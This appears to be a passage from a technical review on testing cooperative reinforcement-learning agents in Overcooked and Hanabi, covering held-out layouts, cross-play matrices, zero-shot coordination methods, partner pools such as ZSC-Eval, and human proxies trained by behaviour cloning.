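Scores on the training levels tended to fall a little at the same time, so a test on those levels can favour the wrong agent. The clearest case is Capture the Flag, a two-team contest for which McKee and colleagues calculated Elo ratings, as used in chess. On a level that all the agents had trained on, those with 100 training levels had the highest rating, 1,245, while those with 10,000 had 1,124. On the held-out levels, the agents with 10,000 training levels had the highest rating, 1,369, while those with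 100 had 1,248. In Overcooked too, teams scored best on a familiar kitchen when they had trained on 100 or 1,000 levels rather than 10,000.

In this study, McKee and colleagues measured the generalization gap by having agents play with copies of themselves, so it is evidence about new layouts with familiar partners. They also paired agents from different training runs. In the held-out Overcooked kitchens, an agent scored higher if it had trained on more levels, and higher still if its partner had too.

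In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) asked whether training on many layouts could replace training with many partners. Their method, cross-environment cooperation (CEC), is ordinary self-play in which the layout keeps changing.

The first test was a toy game. Two agents start on opposite sides of an open grid with two green squares, each equally far from both agents. The agents earn a reward for standing on different green squares and lose a little reward for every step. Ordinary self-play agents settle on who goes to which square, then head for the same square as a partner that learned the opposite assignment. Agents trained by fictitious co-play, which uses a pool of partners, did better with unfamiliar partners but failed once the squares moved.

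The CEC agents trained with random positions and never saw the fixed arrangement. They still scored 0.931 on it with strangers, where an ideal partner would have scored 0.955, and 0.966 on 100 other new arrangements. A harder version adds a pink pair of squares to the green pair, so the agents also have to agree on a colour. CEC scored 0.404 with strangers on the fixed arrangement of this version, compared with 0.251 for the agents trained with a pool and 0.083 for self-play. Varying the layout therefore reduced clashes between conventions but did not eliminate them.

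For Overcooked, Jha and colleagues wrote a generator that works as follows:

1. Pick one of the five original kitchens at random and remove everything except the walls and the floor.
2. Place an onion pile, a plate pile, a pot and a serving area at random on walls that a cook can reach.
3. Add further objects of each kind on the remaining walls.
4. Place the two cooks at random, one on each side if a counter divides the kitchen.
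5. Decide at random whether to rotate the kitchen by 90 degrees, then fill the space around it with walls to make a nine-by-nine grid.
6. Discard the kitchen if its objects are in the same places as in a held-out kitchen.

The researchers calculate that the generator can produce up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ kitchens. They held out the five original layouts and another 100 generated ones, and compared CEC with methods that train on a single layout, including fictitious co-play and E3T. E3T makes the training partner act partly at random and teaches the agent to predict what its partner will do. All the methods trained for 3 billion steps.

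The agents trained by fictitious co-play and E3T scored zero on the 100 generated kitchens. Jha and colleagues explain that an agent in a fixed kitchen can get by with routines, such as walking to a certain square and pressing the button there, without learning what a pot is for. The zeros show how little carries over from a single kitchen, but they are not evidence about the value of varied partners, because both methods trained on only one layout.

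The five original kitchens offer a better comparison. Each single-layout agent was tested in the kitchen it had trained on, while the CEC agents had trained on none of the five. CEC still averaged higher in cross-play, at 130.5 points.

Two variants of CEC rank in one order on the five original kitchens and in the reverse order on 100 generated ones. The first variant trained for another 100 million steps on a single original kitchen. It improved on the original layouts and did far better there than the second variant, but it averaged only 41.7 on the generated layouts, less than plain CEC. The second variant, which combined CEC with the partly random partners of E3T, came last on the original layouts with 28.2 but scored 58.1 on the generated ones.

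An average over generated kitchens also mixes kitchens that require coordination with ones that don't. For instance, if a generator places extra pots and ingredients around the walls of Forced Coordination, one cook may be able to make soup alone. The checks described earlier, such as counting handovers, therefore have to cover a sample of the generated kitchens as well as the original ones.

### Test kitchens from a different source

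McKee and colleagues generated their training and test levels by the same rules. *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge* sets a harder test by using different sources for the two. In training, a program scatters up to 15 walls over a small grid, adds one or two objects of each kind and places the cooks. The test kitchens are the five original layouts and 32 others, which the researchers made by mirroring, rotating and squeezing simpler kitchens. (One caption puts the number of transformed kitchens at 28.)

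The researchers compared four ways of supplying training kitchens. The simplest uses random ones. PLR replays kitchens that the agent still seems able to learn from, and ACCEL makes small edits to such kitchens. PAIRED trains a second network to design kitchens in which one agent does much better than another, since such a gap suggests that a kitchen is solvable but hard. The table shows average scores with the best of the three network designs the researchers tried.

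| Source of training kitchens | Five original layouts | Transformed layouts |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.2 | 13.1 |
| PLR | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| ACCEL | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| PAIRED | 13.1 | 19.9 |
| The five original layouts themselves | 216.8 | – |

Each soup is worth 20 points, and even the PAIRED agents averaged less than one soup per game on the original layouts. Agents with the same network design scored about 217 when they trained directly on those layouts, so the network's size doesn't explain the low scores.

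The training kitchens partly explain the failures. The generator does not check whether a kitchen is solvable, and about a quarter of the random ones were not. Many others required long, inefficient routes. The agents also trained for 400 million steps, compared with 3 billion for the CEC agents. Four current methods failed with this generator, but they might do much better with a better generator or longer training.

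The transformed kitchens test whether an agent has learned something more general than a route. They are grouped so that the best plan within each group is the same apart from rotation or reflection. A person who can cook in one of these kitchens could cook in its mirror image. The agents' scores varied widely within the groups, which the researchers take as a sign that the agents had learned particular spatial patterns. Scores also depended on the shape of the room. PAIRED agents averaged 31.5 in the medium-sized kitchens and 4.7 in the squeezed ones.

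The benchmark also combines new layouts with new partners. The researchers trained a population of partners on each original layout by fictitious co-play and paired them with agents that had never seen that layout. Averaged over the five layouts, the PAIRED agents scored 31 with these partners, compared with 13 in self-play. But the partners knew the kitchen and did most of the cooking, so even a cook who moved entirely at random scored 21 with them. Agents that had trained on the test layouts scored 70.

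In Cramped Room, the random cook's team scored 66 and delivered at least two soups, the benchmark's criterion for solving a kitchen, in 69% of games. The PAIRED agents scored 72 there. A tester who pairs an agent with skilled partners therefore needs to report what a random cook would score in the same kitchen, because otherwise readers could mistake a team score of 72 for successful cooperation in an unfamiliar kitchen.

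### The same agents in two kinds of new kitchen

*The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge* retests the CEC method by retraining Jha and colleagues' agents and running them on the 32 transformed kitchens. The agents averaged 0.46 points, or about one soup in every 43 games. Even the agents trained on random kitchens had scored 13.1 there.

The CEC agents had scored best of those tested on 100 held-out kitchens from their own generator. On the five original layouts, they had averaged 130.5, while the PAIRED agents averaged 13.1. That comparison is imperfect because the CEC figure comes from cross-play and the PAIRED figure from self-play, but the scores differ tenfold. Each team's agents outscored the other's on a different set of kitchens, and both sets were new to all the agents.

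One likely reason is that the CEC agents already knew the shape of every kitchen in their original tests, which used the five original layouts and 100 held-out kitchens. Their generator rearranges the objects but takes its wall patterns from the five original layouts, and the held-out kitchens have the same patterns. *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge* argues that this effectively gave the agents access to the test layouts. That slightly overstates the problem, because the agents did have to cope with new positions for every pot and onion pile. But they never had to find their way around a room of a new shape.

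This also changes what the large number of test kitchens is worth. For a claim about rooms of other shapes, 100 kitchens with five wall patterns are five groups of about 20. Suppose that half of the variation in scores between kitchens comes from the wall pattern. The number of independent kitchens that would give an equally precise estimate is then

$$\frac{100}{1 + (20 - 1) \times 0.5} \approx 10$$

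If the wall pattern accounted for all the variation, the effective number of kitchens would be five, and generating another million from the same five patterns would barely help.

Another possible reason is the format of the levels. The CEC agents take a nine-by-nine grid as input, whereas *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge* uses six-by-nine grids. Running an agent built for one format in the other requires adding or removing rows. If the kitchen then sits in a part of the grid that was always wall during training, an agent may fail for reasons that have nothing to do with cooking or cooperation. Such details can have a large effect. In one of the OvercookedV2 kitchens that Gessler and colleagues designed, Benintendi and colleagues later more than doubled one method's score with strangers just by changing the agents' view.

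The retest does not show which reason is right. *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge* calls it preliminary and describes it in one paragraph, without explaining how the researchers fitted the levels to the agents or giving the retrained agents' score on the original five kitchens. A score near 130 on those kitchens, in the same format, would show that the retraining had worked and that the format was not the problem.

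Rotation is an unlikely cause, since the CEC agents had trained on rotated kitchens. Researchers could test the wall patterns directly by training agents on four of the five patterns and testing them on the fifth, with each pattern left out in turn. Since the format and software would stay the same, a large drop in performance would show that the agents depend on familiar room shapes.

Until someone runs these checks, 0.46 is weak evidence that CEC agents cannot handle new rooms. It is still a good reason not to accept "new layouts" as a complete description of a test. A report needs to specify:

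- where the test layouts came from (the training generator, another generator or a human designer) and what they share with the training layouts, such as wall patterns, room size or the number of pots
- what makes a layout count as new (Jha and colleagues' rule excludes only exact matches in the positions of the objects, so moving a single onion pile by one square is enough)
- how the designers fitted layouts of different sizes to the agent's input
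- whether every layout is solvable, and what a random cook scores there with the same partner

*Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (You, Ha and colleagues, 2025) uses "unseen" in yet another sense. The researchers generated 6,000 training kitchens, each seven squares by five, with at least 12 free squares and at least five objects such as pots and onion piles. A path-finding program checked that the cooks could reach the objects. The researchers then tested on five kitchens from an earlier study, chosen by the rewards earned there to range from easy to hard. Their training method keeps returning to the combinations of kitchen and partner on which the agent scores lowest. With a human proxy as the partner, it beat three other training methods on all five test kitchens.

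Five kitchens are again too few for a win in all of them to be conclusive. If two methods were equally good and the kitchens were a random sample, one or the other would win in all five about 6% of the time. Winning in 61 of 100 kitchens would be stronger evidence. You et al. ran 100 games for each result, but in only five kitchens.

### Varying partners and layouts together

The CEC agents trained in many kitchens, but only with copies of themselves. Zhang and colleagues looked for the limits of this approach in a simple foraging game. Two agents move around a grid with two goals, and earn a reward only if both reach the same goal and stay there. The researchers tested each method with familiar and new partners, and with familiar and new goal positions.

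Every method did well when both the goal positions and the partner were familiar. Ordinary self-play and fictitious co-play failed when the goals moved. CEC handled new goal positions with a familiar partner, but its score dropped with a new one. In Jha and colleagues' toy game, though, CEC agents had done almost as well with strangers as an ideal partner would. The two games are similar, except that agents have to split up in one and meet in the other. Whether varied layouts are enough to prepare an agent for strangers therefore depends on the game, so success in one toy game doesn't reliably predict success in another.

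Zhang and colleagues' method, cross-environment co-play (CECP), varies both the partners and the layouts. They first train six partners by self-play across many generated layouts and keep an early, a middle and a late version of each. They then train the main agent with these partners, also across many layouts. The main agent also learns to predict the next state of the game, which requires it to anticipate what its partner will do next. In the foraging game with new partners and new goal positions, CECP scored about twice as much as CEC.

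In Overcooked, Zhang and colleagues held out the five original layouts and 100 generated ones. CECP had the best average in cross-play on the original five, even though five rival methods had trained separately on each of them. On the 100 generated layouts, those five methods failed and CECP beat CEC.

Variety alone does not explain CECP's success. The E3T variant of CEC also combined many kitchens with unpredictable partners, but it did badly on the original layouts. When Zhang and colleagues removed the prediction task from CECP, its cross-play scores clearly fell. CECP needs several times as much computation as CEC because it has to train a population of partners before it can train the main agent.

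CECP's partners were also not unusually varied. Zhang and colleagues measured how differently the partners in each method's pool act in the same situation, on a scale where zero means they all act alike. Averaged over the original layouts, CECP's pool scored 0.30 and fictitious co-play's scored 0.31. The pool for CoMeDi, which is designed to produce diverse partners, scored 0.43, yet CECP did better in cross-play. A more varied pool therefore probably doesn't explain CECP's lead over these two methods on the original layouts. The range of layouts and the prediction task are more plausible explanations.

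Zhang and colleagues used Jha and colleagues' generator for both training and testing, so CECP's test kitchens have the same five wall patterns as its training kitchens. Its scores therefore don't measure how well it would do in a room of a different shape.

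## Testing with artificial partners the agent has never met

CECP's lead in cross-play is an average over many pairs of agents. Very different sets of results can have the same average, so the full table, called a cross-play matrix, helps to explain the lead.

### Reading a cross-play matrix

To build a matrix, a tester pairs every agent with a copy of itself and with each of the others, then enters the average scores in a grid. Here is an invented example with four agents in an Overcooked kitchen. The row shows which agent starts on the left, and the column shows its partner.

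| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1** | 200 | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| **Agent 2** | 40 | 220 | 20 | 20 |
| **Agent 3** | 20 | 0 | 200 | 60 |
| **Agent 4** | 20 | 40 | 20 | 180 |

The four diagonal cells, where each agent plays with a copy of itself, average 200. The other 12 cells, which pair different agents, average 25. The self-play gap is therefore 175, which means the agents cook well only with their own copies.

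Other patterns point to other problems. If one agent fails with everyone, its row and column are low and the rest of the matrix is high. If the agents have settled on two rival conventions, the high scores form two blocks. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, look for such blocks by calculating how compatible each pair of agents is:

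$$\text{compatibility}(A, B) = \frac{S(A, B) + S(B, A)}{S(A, A) + S(B, B)}$$

For agents 1 and 3, this comes to (40 + 20) / (200 + 200) = 0.15. A value near 1 would mean they play about as well together as with their own copies.

Only four agents produced the 12 cells outside the diagonal, so the 12 results are not independent. One weak agent would affect six of them. Wolski and colleagues therefore use each agent in only one cross-play pairing per implementation when they calculate error bars. They also find that cross-play scores tend to cluster around several distinct values, so a test with few seeds can miss a cluster.

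### When agents match without adapting

Suppose every seed of a method learns to go clockwise round Coordination Ring. Every cell of the matrix is then about 200 and the gap is zero, although no agent has learned to respond to a partner who goes the other way. A second method whose agents all go anticlockwise would also pass the test. The clash appears only when the tester pairs agents from the two methods with each other.

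Bard and colleagues found that Hanabi agents trained with Rainbow, a standard learning method, arrived at nearly identical strategies in every run. They mostly gave hints about rank, usually to show that the partner's newest card was playable. The agents could remember only the last action, which the researchers suspect left them few strategies to choose from. Cross-play among these agents would have produced good scores, but the best of them scored badly with agents trained by another method.

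Human partners can expose the same weakness. For a 2020 trial, Hu and colleagues picked a published self-play agent that had done well in cross-play. It averaged 23.99 points with a copy of itself and 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in random seed. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 9.15 with it.

An agent can also be tested with partners trained by a new implementation of its own method, which is a bigger change than a new seed but a smaller one than a new method. Wolski and colleagues wrote 22 versions of Other-Play, a zero-shot coordination method, varying details such as network type and learning schedule. They tested these versions in Yokai, a benchmark recently proposed as an alternative to Hanabi. Half played too badly with their own copies to be worth testing further. Among the other 11, agents scored 4.89 on average with partners from the same version and 4.85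 with partners from other versions.

This result is encouraging for strict zero-shot coordination, but it covers only one method in one game and provides no evidence about partners trained by a different method.

### Removing arbitrary conventions in Hanabi

By 2019, self-play scores in Hanabi were close to the maximum. SPARTA, which adds search during play to learned policies, reached 24.61 out of 25 in two-player games. A team can reach such a score with an arbitrary code, as long as all its members share it.

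Other-Play, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2020, removes some of these codes during training. It uses the game's symmetries, which are ways of relabelling the game that leave its rules unchanged. In Hanabi, for instance, swapping red and blue everywhere makes no difference. If *J* is the expected score, π¹ and π² are the policies of the two players, and φ is a relabelling drawn at random from the set Φ of all symmetries, Other-Play looks for

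$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\left[J\left(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)\right)\right]$$

One ordinary self-play agent used a hint about a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", while another agent from a separate run used the same hint to mean "play your second card". Other-Play randomly relabels the five colours for each player in every game, so such a code fails in training because the partner sees a different colour each time.

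The same reasoning solves the lever game. Relabelling shuffles the nine equal levers but does not change the one worth 0.9, so both players can rely on it.

Hu and colleagues added Other-Play to SAD, then the leading learning method for Hanabi. They also tried an extra training task in which agents predict whether their own cards are playable. They trained 12 agents for each combination, using four network designs with three seeds each.

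| Training | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| SAD + Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| SAD + prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| SAD + both | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

The differences in cross-play barely show in the self-play column. Other-Play helped a lot, but the prediction task alone helped slightly more. Hu and colleagues think this task encourages agents to rely on what the hints actually reveal.

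The last column shows how much one agent can matter. With the prediction task alone, removing the worst of the 12 agents raises the average from 17.65 to 21.09, so that agent must have averaged only about half a point with the other 11. With both additions, the worst agent still averaged about 20. A tester who reported only the means would miss that one method occasionally produces an agent that the others can't play with. Dropping the worst agent helps with diagnosis, but the full average is the fairer estimate of what a new training run would produce.

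Cross-play scores also vary between studies. The SAD agents in *Generalized Beliefs for Cooperative AI* (2022) had the same self-play average of 23.97 but scored 6.26 in cross-play instead of 2.52. A new method's advantage can therefore depend on whether its designers retrained the older method or copied its score from an earlier paper.

Other-Play has two main limits. First, it removes only codes that treat equivalent things differently. One agent trained with it used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". This is as arbitrary as a code based on red, but Other-Play doesn't remove it because it treats all colours alike. Second, Other-Play requires the symmetries as input, and finding them is computationally hard, as Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) point out in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*. In *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025), agents discover a broader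 kind of symmetry for themselves.

Cui and colleagues train a ladder of agents without using symmetries. Each agent learns to play with the one below it, and all the levels train at the same time. The resulting agents were competitive with other methods in cross-play. Hu and colleagues had tried a version of this idea in 2020, and its first five levels scored between 0.95 and 2.48. Whether an idea appears to work can evidently depend on details of training.

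Off-belief learning, which Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Off-Belief Learning*, changes how an agent interprets its partner. When the agent works out what its own cards might be, it assumes that all past moves came from a fixed policy π₀. When it plans ahead, it assumes that everyone will follow the new policy π₁, which it is still learning. The value it assigns to its position is

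$$\text{value} = \sum_{h} P(h \mid \text{view}, \pi_0)\; W(h, \pi_1)$$

Here *h* is a possible full history of the game, including the hidden cards, and the view is everything the player has seen and done. *P* is the probability of that history if everyone had followed π₀ so far, and *W* is the team's expected score from there if everyone follows π₁.

If π₀ chooses moves at random, a hint that a card is green means only that the card is green, because a random player has no reason to choose one hint over another. The agent still learns to give useful hints, since it expects its partner to act sensibly on the facts. Agents trained this way scored 20.92 in self-play, which shows how well a team can do in Hanabi without conventions.

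Repeating the procedure with π₁ in place of the random policy produces a second level, which does draw conclusions from a partner's choices. For example, if a partner avoids a move that looks good, the agent infers that the partner knows a reason not to make it. Further levels work the same way. Because every run starts from the same random policy, the inferences don't depend on chance differences between training runs.

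Hu and colleagues prove that off-belief learning has exactly one solution for a given π₀ and a fixed amount of randomness in the agents' choices. If training fully converged, separately trained agents would be identical, so their cross-play score would equal their self-play score, which is 20.92 at the first level. In practice, Hu and colleagues report significantly higher cross-play scores than earlier methods achieved, particularly after several levels.

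This solves the strict problem of zero-shot coordination by making every run produce the same agent. Because the agents are the same, the cross-play score is no evidence that the agent can adapt to a partner trained in another way. Hu and colleagues therefore also tested it with three other kinds of partner, including one trained to imitate people, and found that it played well with them.

### A held-out pool and ten games to watch

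The original Hanabi proposal included a direct test of adaptation. For each held-out partner, Bard and colleagues recommend the following procedure:

1. Give the agent ten games that the partner played with copies of itself.
2. Let the agent play a single game with the partner, in a random seat.
3. Erase the agent's memory of both.
4. Repeat this at least 1,000 times, using at least 100 different sets of ten games.

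The agent watches the ten games but doesn't play in them. Bard and colleagues mention a harder alternative, in which the agent plays ten warm-up games with the partner. In games with more than two players, copies of the same partner fill all the other seats, so the agent's score doesn't suffer because two different partners play badly together. Reported results should also include the partners' self-play scores and a matrix of their scores with each other, which shows whether the pool is diverse. A tester could measure how much the agent learned from the ten games by also running it without them and comparing the scores.

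Researchers have mostly not followed this proposal. Bard and colleagues' own agents could not use the recorded games. The definition of zero-shot coordination that became popular a year later excludes such games because neither player may have any data about the other. Wolski and colleagues point out that nearly all tests of zero-shot coordination vary only the seed. Some Overcooked methods do learn from earlier games with a partner, as Ni and colleagues note of PECAN, but they do not provide a common test with a shared pool.

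Bard and colleagues also met practical obstacles when they tried pairing their trained agents with SmartBot, a hand-written Hanabi program that assumes its partners follow the same rules. SmartBot crashed whenever a partner made a move that it treated as impossible, and simple fixes brought the score only to zero. Bard and colleagues hoped that standard pools of partners would become available, which would spare each team this work.

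### How the choice of partners changes the ranking

Pairing agents across methods creates a fairness problem. If the pool includes partners that one method trained with, that method has an advantage. If the tester removes them for that method only, the methods no longer face the same partners. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built *ZSC-Eval*, a toolkit for testing zero-shot coordination, to supply a separate pool. It works as follows in Overcooked:

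1. Draw a random set of preferences for a partner, such as a bonus for putting onions in pots or a penalty for fetching dishes. At most three preferences count at once, and the partner still earns the normal reward for soup.
2. Train this partner alongside a second agent that receives only the normal reward. The second agent becomes an approximate best response, meaning an agent that does as well as possible with that partner.
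3. Discard partners that cannot deliver a soup even with their best response.
4. Describe each best response by how often it picks up onions, delivers soups and so on, and select the partners whose best responses differ most.
5. Add earlier, less skilled versions of the selected partners.

The fourth step compares the best responses because partners can behave differently and still require the same response. A cook who stands in a corner and one who paces a side passage both leave the agent to make the soup alone, so testing with both would add little. To choose a varied set, the toolkit puts the similarities between best responses into a matrix and looks for a subset with a large determinant. The determinant is zero if two best responses have identical profiles, and it grows as the responses become more different.

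Each agent then receives a best-response proximity score. For a two-player game it is

$$\text{BR-Prox} = \underset{\text{partners}}{\text{IQM}}\ \frac{S(\text{agent}, \text{partner})}{S(\text{best response}, \text{partner})}$$

where IQM is the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the values. Suppose an agent scores 60 with a weak partner, whose best response would score 80, and 120 with an expert, whose best response would score 240. The raw scores suggest that it works better with the expert. The ratios, 0.75 and 0.5, show that it wastes more of the expert's ability.

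The best responses are trained agents, so a poorly trained one inflates the scores of the agents compared with it. The interquartile mean also ignores the lowest quarter of the results, so an agent could score zero with a quarter of its partners without affecting the summary. Wang and colleagues recommend publishing the spread of scores as well, but a tester worried about failures needs the result for every partner.

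To check the toolkit, Wang and colleagues ranked five methods using different kinds of partner and compared these rankings with one from a trial with 145 people. Each column shows the ranking with one kind of partner. The last row for each layout gives the Spearman correlation with the human ranking, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse order.

| Layout | Method | People | ZSC-Eval partners | Human proxy | Self-play partners |
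|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | HSP | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| | MEP | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| | FCP | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| | COLE | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| | Self-play | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| | *Correlation* | – | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Counter Circuit | HSP | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| | MEP | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| | FCP | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| | COLE | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| | Self-play | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| | *Correlation* | – | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

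In Counter Circuit, researchers who tested with self-play partners would have ranked COLE first and HSP fourth, but when the agents played with people, HSP came first and COLE fourth.

Plain self-play ranked last with every kind of partner, which inflates the correlations between rankings. When it is excluded, the correlation between the self-play-partner ranking and the human ranking in Counter Circuit falls from 0.10 to −0.80. The ZSC-Eval ranking still has a correlation of 1.00 with the human ranking there and 0.80 in Coordination Ring. But the four remaining methods have only 24 possible orders, and a random order would correlate with the human ranking at 0.80 or better about one time in six. The evidence for ZSC-Eval is encouraging, but it comes from two layouts, and in one of them the human proxy did equally well.

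The toolkit may also favour HSP, which builds its training pool in much the same way, from partners with randomly chosen preferences. HSP ranked first in 13 of the 27 combinations of layout and population size that Wang and colleagues tested, more than any other method. In Coordination Ring, ZSC-Eval ranked it one place higher than people did. A stricter comparison would use test partners whose preferences concern different events from those in HSP's training.

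Wang and colleagues also split the test partners into moderate and expert halves at the median self-play score. Relative to the best responses, the methods did worse with the experts, and larger training pools helped less with them too. The researchers suggest that the methods don't generate enough experts with different styles. Fictitious co-play, for instance, gets much of its variety from half-trained partners, which may give an agent practice in covering for mistakes but little in keeping up with a skilled cook. A test pool of mainly weak partners would hide this problem.

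The methods perform similarly on some layouts. In Forced Coordination and Asymmetric Advantages, even plain self-play did well with the ZSC-Eval partners. The differences grew when Wang and colleagues added more recipes or designed kitchens where the cooks had to pass things in both directions. In a football game with three cooperating players, self-play scored 0.20 and the five methods that train with a population scored between 0.75 and 0.81. The confidence intervals of those five methods overlap, so the test shows that training with varied partners helps, but not which of the five is best.

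### Testing single situations

Even with a good pool of partners, an average score can hide a rare failure. If a situation comes up in 2% of games and the team loses 200 points each time, the average falls by only 4 points. Knott and colleagues address this with unit tests that check separately whether the agent acts reasonably in each such situation.

The trouble Gessler and colleagues had in Cramped Room would make a suitable test. The game would start with plates on several counters and an empty pot, and the agent would pass if it put an onion in the pot within, say, 50 steps. A second test could use a partner who stands still in front of the onions. Each test needs its own pass rate, because averaging them would bring back the original problem.

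Unit tests cover only the situations that somebody thought of, so they don't measure how often an agent will fail with new partners. They are most useful alongside a broad pool of partners. When an agent scores badly with one partner, the tester can watch those games, find where cooperation failed and turn that moment into a new test.

### Two adaptation results from 2026

The method by Kang and colleagues, which trains partners to avoid randomly chosen states, did especially well in the game Multi-Destination Spread. Four agents start in the middle of a small grid and have to cover four goals, which they can divide among themselves in 24 ways. Ordinary self-play agents scored 990 out of 1,000 with their own copies but only 77 with unfamiliar agents trained by the same method. With unfamiliar partners, the best earlier method scored 236 and the new one scored 957.

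High cross-play could mean that all the new agents had learned the same division of goals. Kang and colleagues therefore also paired them with agents from five other methods, both in this game and in the five original Overcooked layouts. The new method had the highest average in both. This is better evidence of adaptation than cross-play within one method, but each method's average excludes partners trained with that same method, so each was tested with a different set of partners.

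The Overcooked layouts were not held-out, because Kang and colleagues had tuned the new method on cross-play scores there. As in OvercookedV2, ranking methods by the self-play gap would mislead. In Counter Circuit, the new method had a gap of 78 points, compared with about 4 for fictitious co-play, but it scored higher with strangers (168 versus 107).

Ni and colleagues try to make agents adapt during the game. Their method groups the training partners using the compatibility formula and trains a specialist agent for each group. With a new partner, it predicts what the partner is trying to do, works out which group the partner most resembles and switches to that group's specialist.

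The first test was a signalling game. Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four letters, and Bob either guesses the number or passes. No fixed reading of the letters works with every Alice, but the game reveals the number after each round, so Bob can work out her code over 16 rounds. With a small pool of training partners, the new method did about as well as a single agent trained with all of them. As the pool grew, the single agent fell behind.

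Ni and colleagues tested in Overcooked with ten held-out partners, using the five original layouts and two others. The new method matched or beat the single agent on six of the seven layouts when the cooks could see the whole kitchen, and on all seven when they couldn't. The held-out partners came from the same kind of training as the practice partners, self-play with randomly altered rewards, although the paper describes this as a test across algorithms. The result therefore supports a claim about new partners of that kind. A test with the agents of Kang and colleagues or the ZSC-Eval pool would show whether it extends further.

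## Using models of people in place of people

The artificial partners described so far either learned by playing for points or followed hand-written rules. A human proxy learns from records of people's games instead. It costs little to run and uses the same policy for every research team, so researchers can repeat each other's tests. But a proxy makes mistakes that people wouldn't make, and the team's score doesn't show which partner was at fault.

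### How cloning works and where it fails

Behaviour cloning splits recorded games into examples. Each example pairs everything a player had seen up to some point with the move the player then made. A neural network reads the first part and gives every legal move a probability. Training adjusts the network to reduce

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log \pi(a_t \mid h_t)$$

where *N* is the number of recorded moves, *h* is what the player had seen, *a* is the move the player made, and π is the probability the network gave to that move. The loss is low when the network expects the moves that people made. The game's score plays no part, so the network never learns what a move leads to.

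The network also gets no feedback on situations that people never reached. Suppose 1% of a clone's moves are ones that no person would make. Two-player Hanabi games last about 66 moves, so nearly half of games would contain at least one such move. Each one can lead to a position unlike any in the records, where the next prediction is little better than a guess, so one error tends to lead to more.

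Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, measured this problem in Hanabi. They trained two clones on 101,096 two-player games and two more on 46,525 three-player games, then had each clone play 5,000 games with copies of itself. The right-hand columns of the table show the same networks after a second stage of training, described below.

| Players | Clone: mean score | Clone: games scoring zero | After second stage: mean score | After second stage: games scoring zero |
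|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19.6 | 11.4% | 22.6 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 19.0 | 17.7% | 23.0 | 0.04% |
| 3 | 5.2 | 75.8% | 20.9 | 0.3% |
| 3 | 7.3 | 66.0% | 21.2 | 0.2% |

In games where the clones avoided a third wrong play, their average score works out at between 21 and 23 points, close to the 23 points averaged by the people they copied. The clones therefore play much like people until something goes wrong, after which they often lose all their points.

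A clone can change how agents rank because the share of games it ruins depends on its partner. If it ruined 15% of games with every partner, an agent that scores 20 with people would score 17 with the clone, and the ranking would stay the same because every agent would lose the same share. But an agent that makes sensible but unusual moves puts the clone in situations outside its training data more often than an agent that plays like the recorded people. A person would be puzzled for a moment and carry on, while the clone may ruin the game. The agent then scores lower for being unusual, even if people would have found it easy to work with.

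In the first Overcooked experiment, low scores with the proxy on the Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit layouts may likewise reflect the weakness of the clones there.

### Cloning followed by reinforcement learning

Dizdarević and colleagues built their public test for Hanabi agents, the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge (AH2AC2), around partners meant to play like people without collapsing. The test draws on 147,621 games from Hanab Live, a website where people play Hanabi.

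After cloning, each network plays 5 billion steps of self-play. Reinforcement learning rewards it for points, and a second term in its training keeps it close to the clone it started from:

$$\text{loss} = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{game}} + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\text{clone} \,\|\, \text{proxy})$$

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\text{clone} \,\|\, \text{proxy}) = \sum_{a} \text{clone}(a \mid h)\,\log\frac{\text{clone}(a \mid h)}{\text{proxy}(a \mid h)}$$

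The first term falls as the network gets better at the game. The second is zero when the proxy and the clone give every move the same probability, and it grows quickly if the proxy stops making moves to which the clone gives high probability. The weight λ sets the balance between the two terms. The researchers used 0.3 and 0.2 for the two-player proxies, and 0.1 and 0.15 for the three-player ones.

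When the researchers set λ to zero, the agents soon lost the ability to play like the clone and hadn't learned a good strategy of their own by the end of training. A three-player agent trained this way scored 3.99 with its own copies and only 6.93 with two proxies. The clone it started from scored 7.19 with its own copies and 18.92 with two proxies, which suggests the proxies had kept the clone's conventions.

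In two-player games that none of the networks had trained on, the clones' most likely move matched the human move 67% of the time, and the proxies' matched it 63%. In three-player games the figures were 51% and 44%. The second stage therefore made the proxies slightly worse at imitating people, but left almost no collapses. The proxies also gave hints about as often as people did, and had about as much information about the cards they played.

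Dizdarević and colleagues also went through one of the proxies' games move by move. They marked seven of the first 56 moves as breaches of the conventions that Hanab Live players use, mostly because the proxy had confused one convention with another. At one point, a proxy was told to play a blue 3 and failed to play it for three turns in a row. The researchers consider such mistakes very human. But if the other player had been an agent under test, the delay would have counted against the agent.

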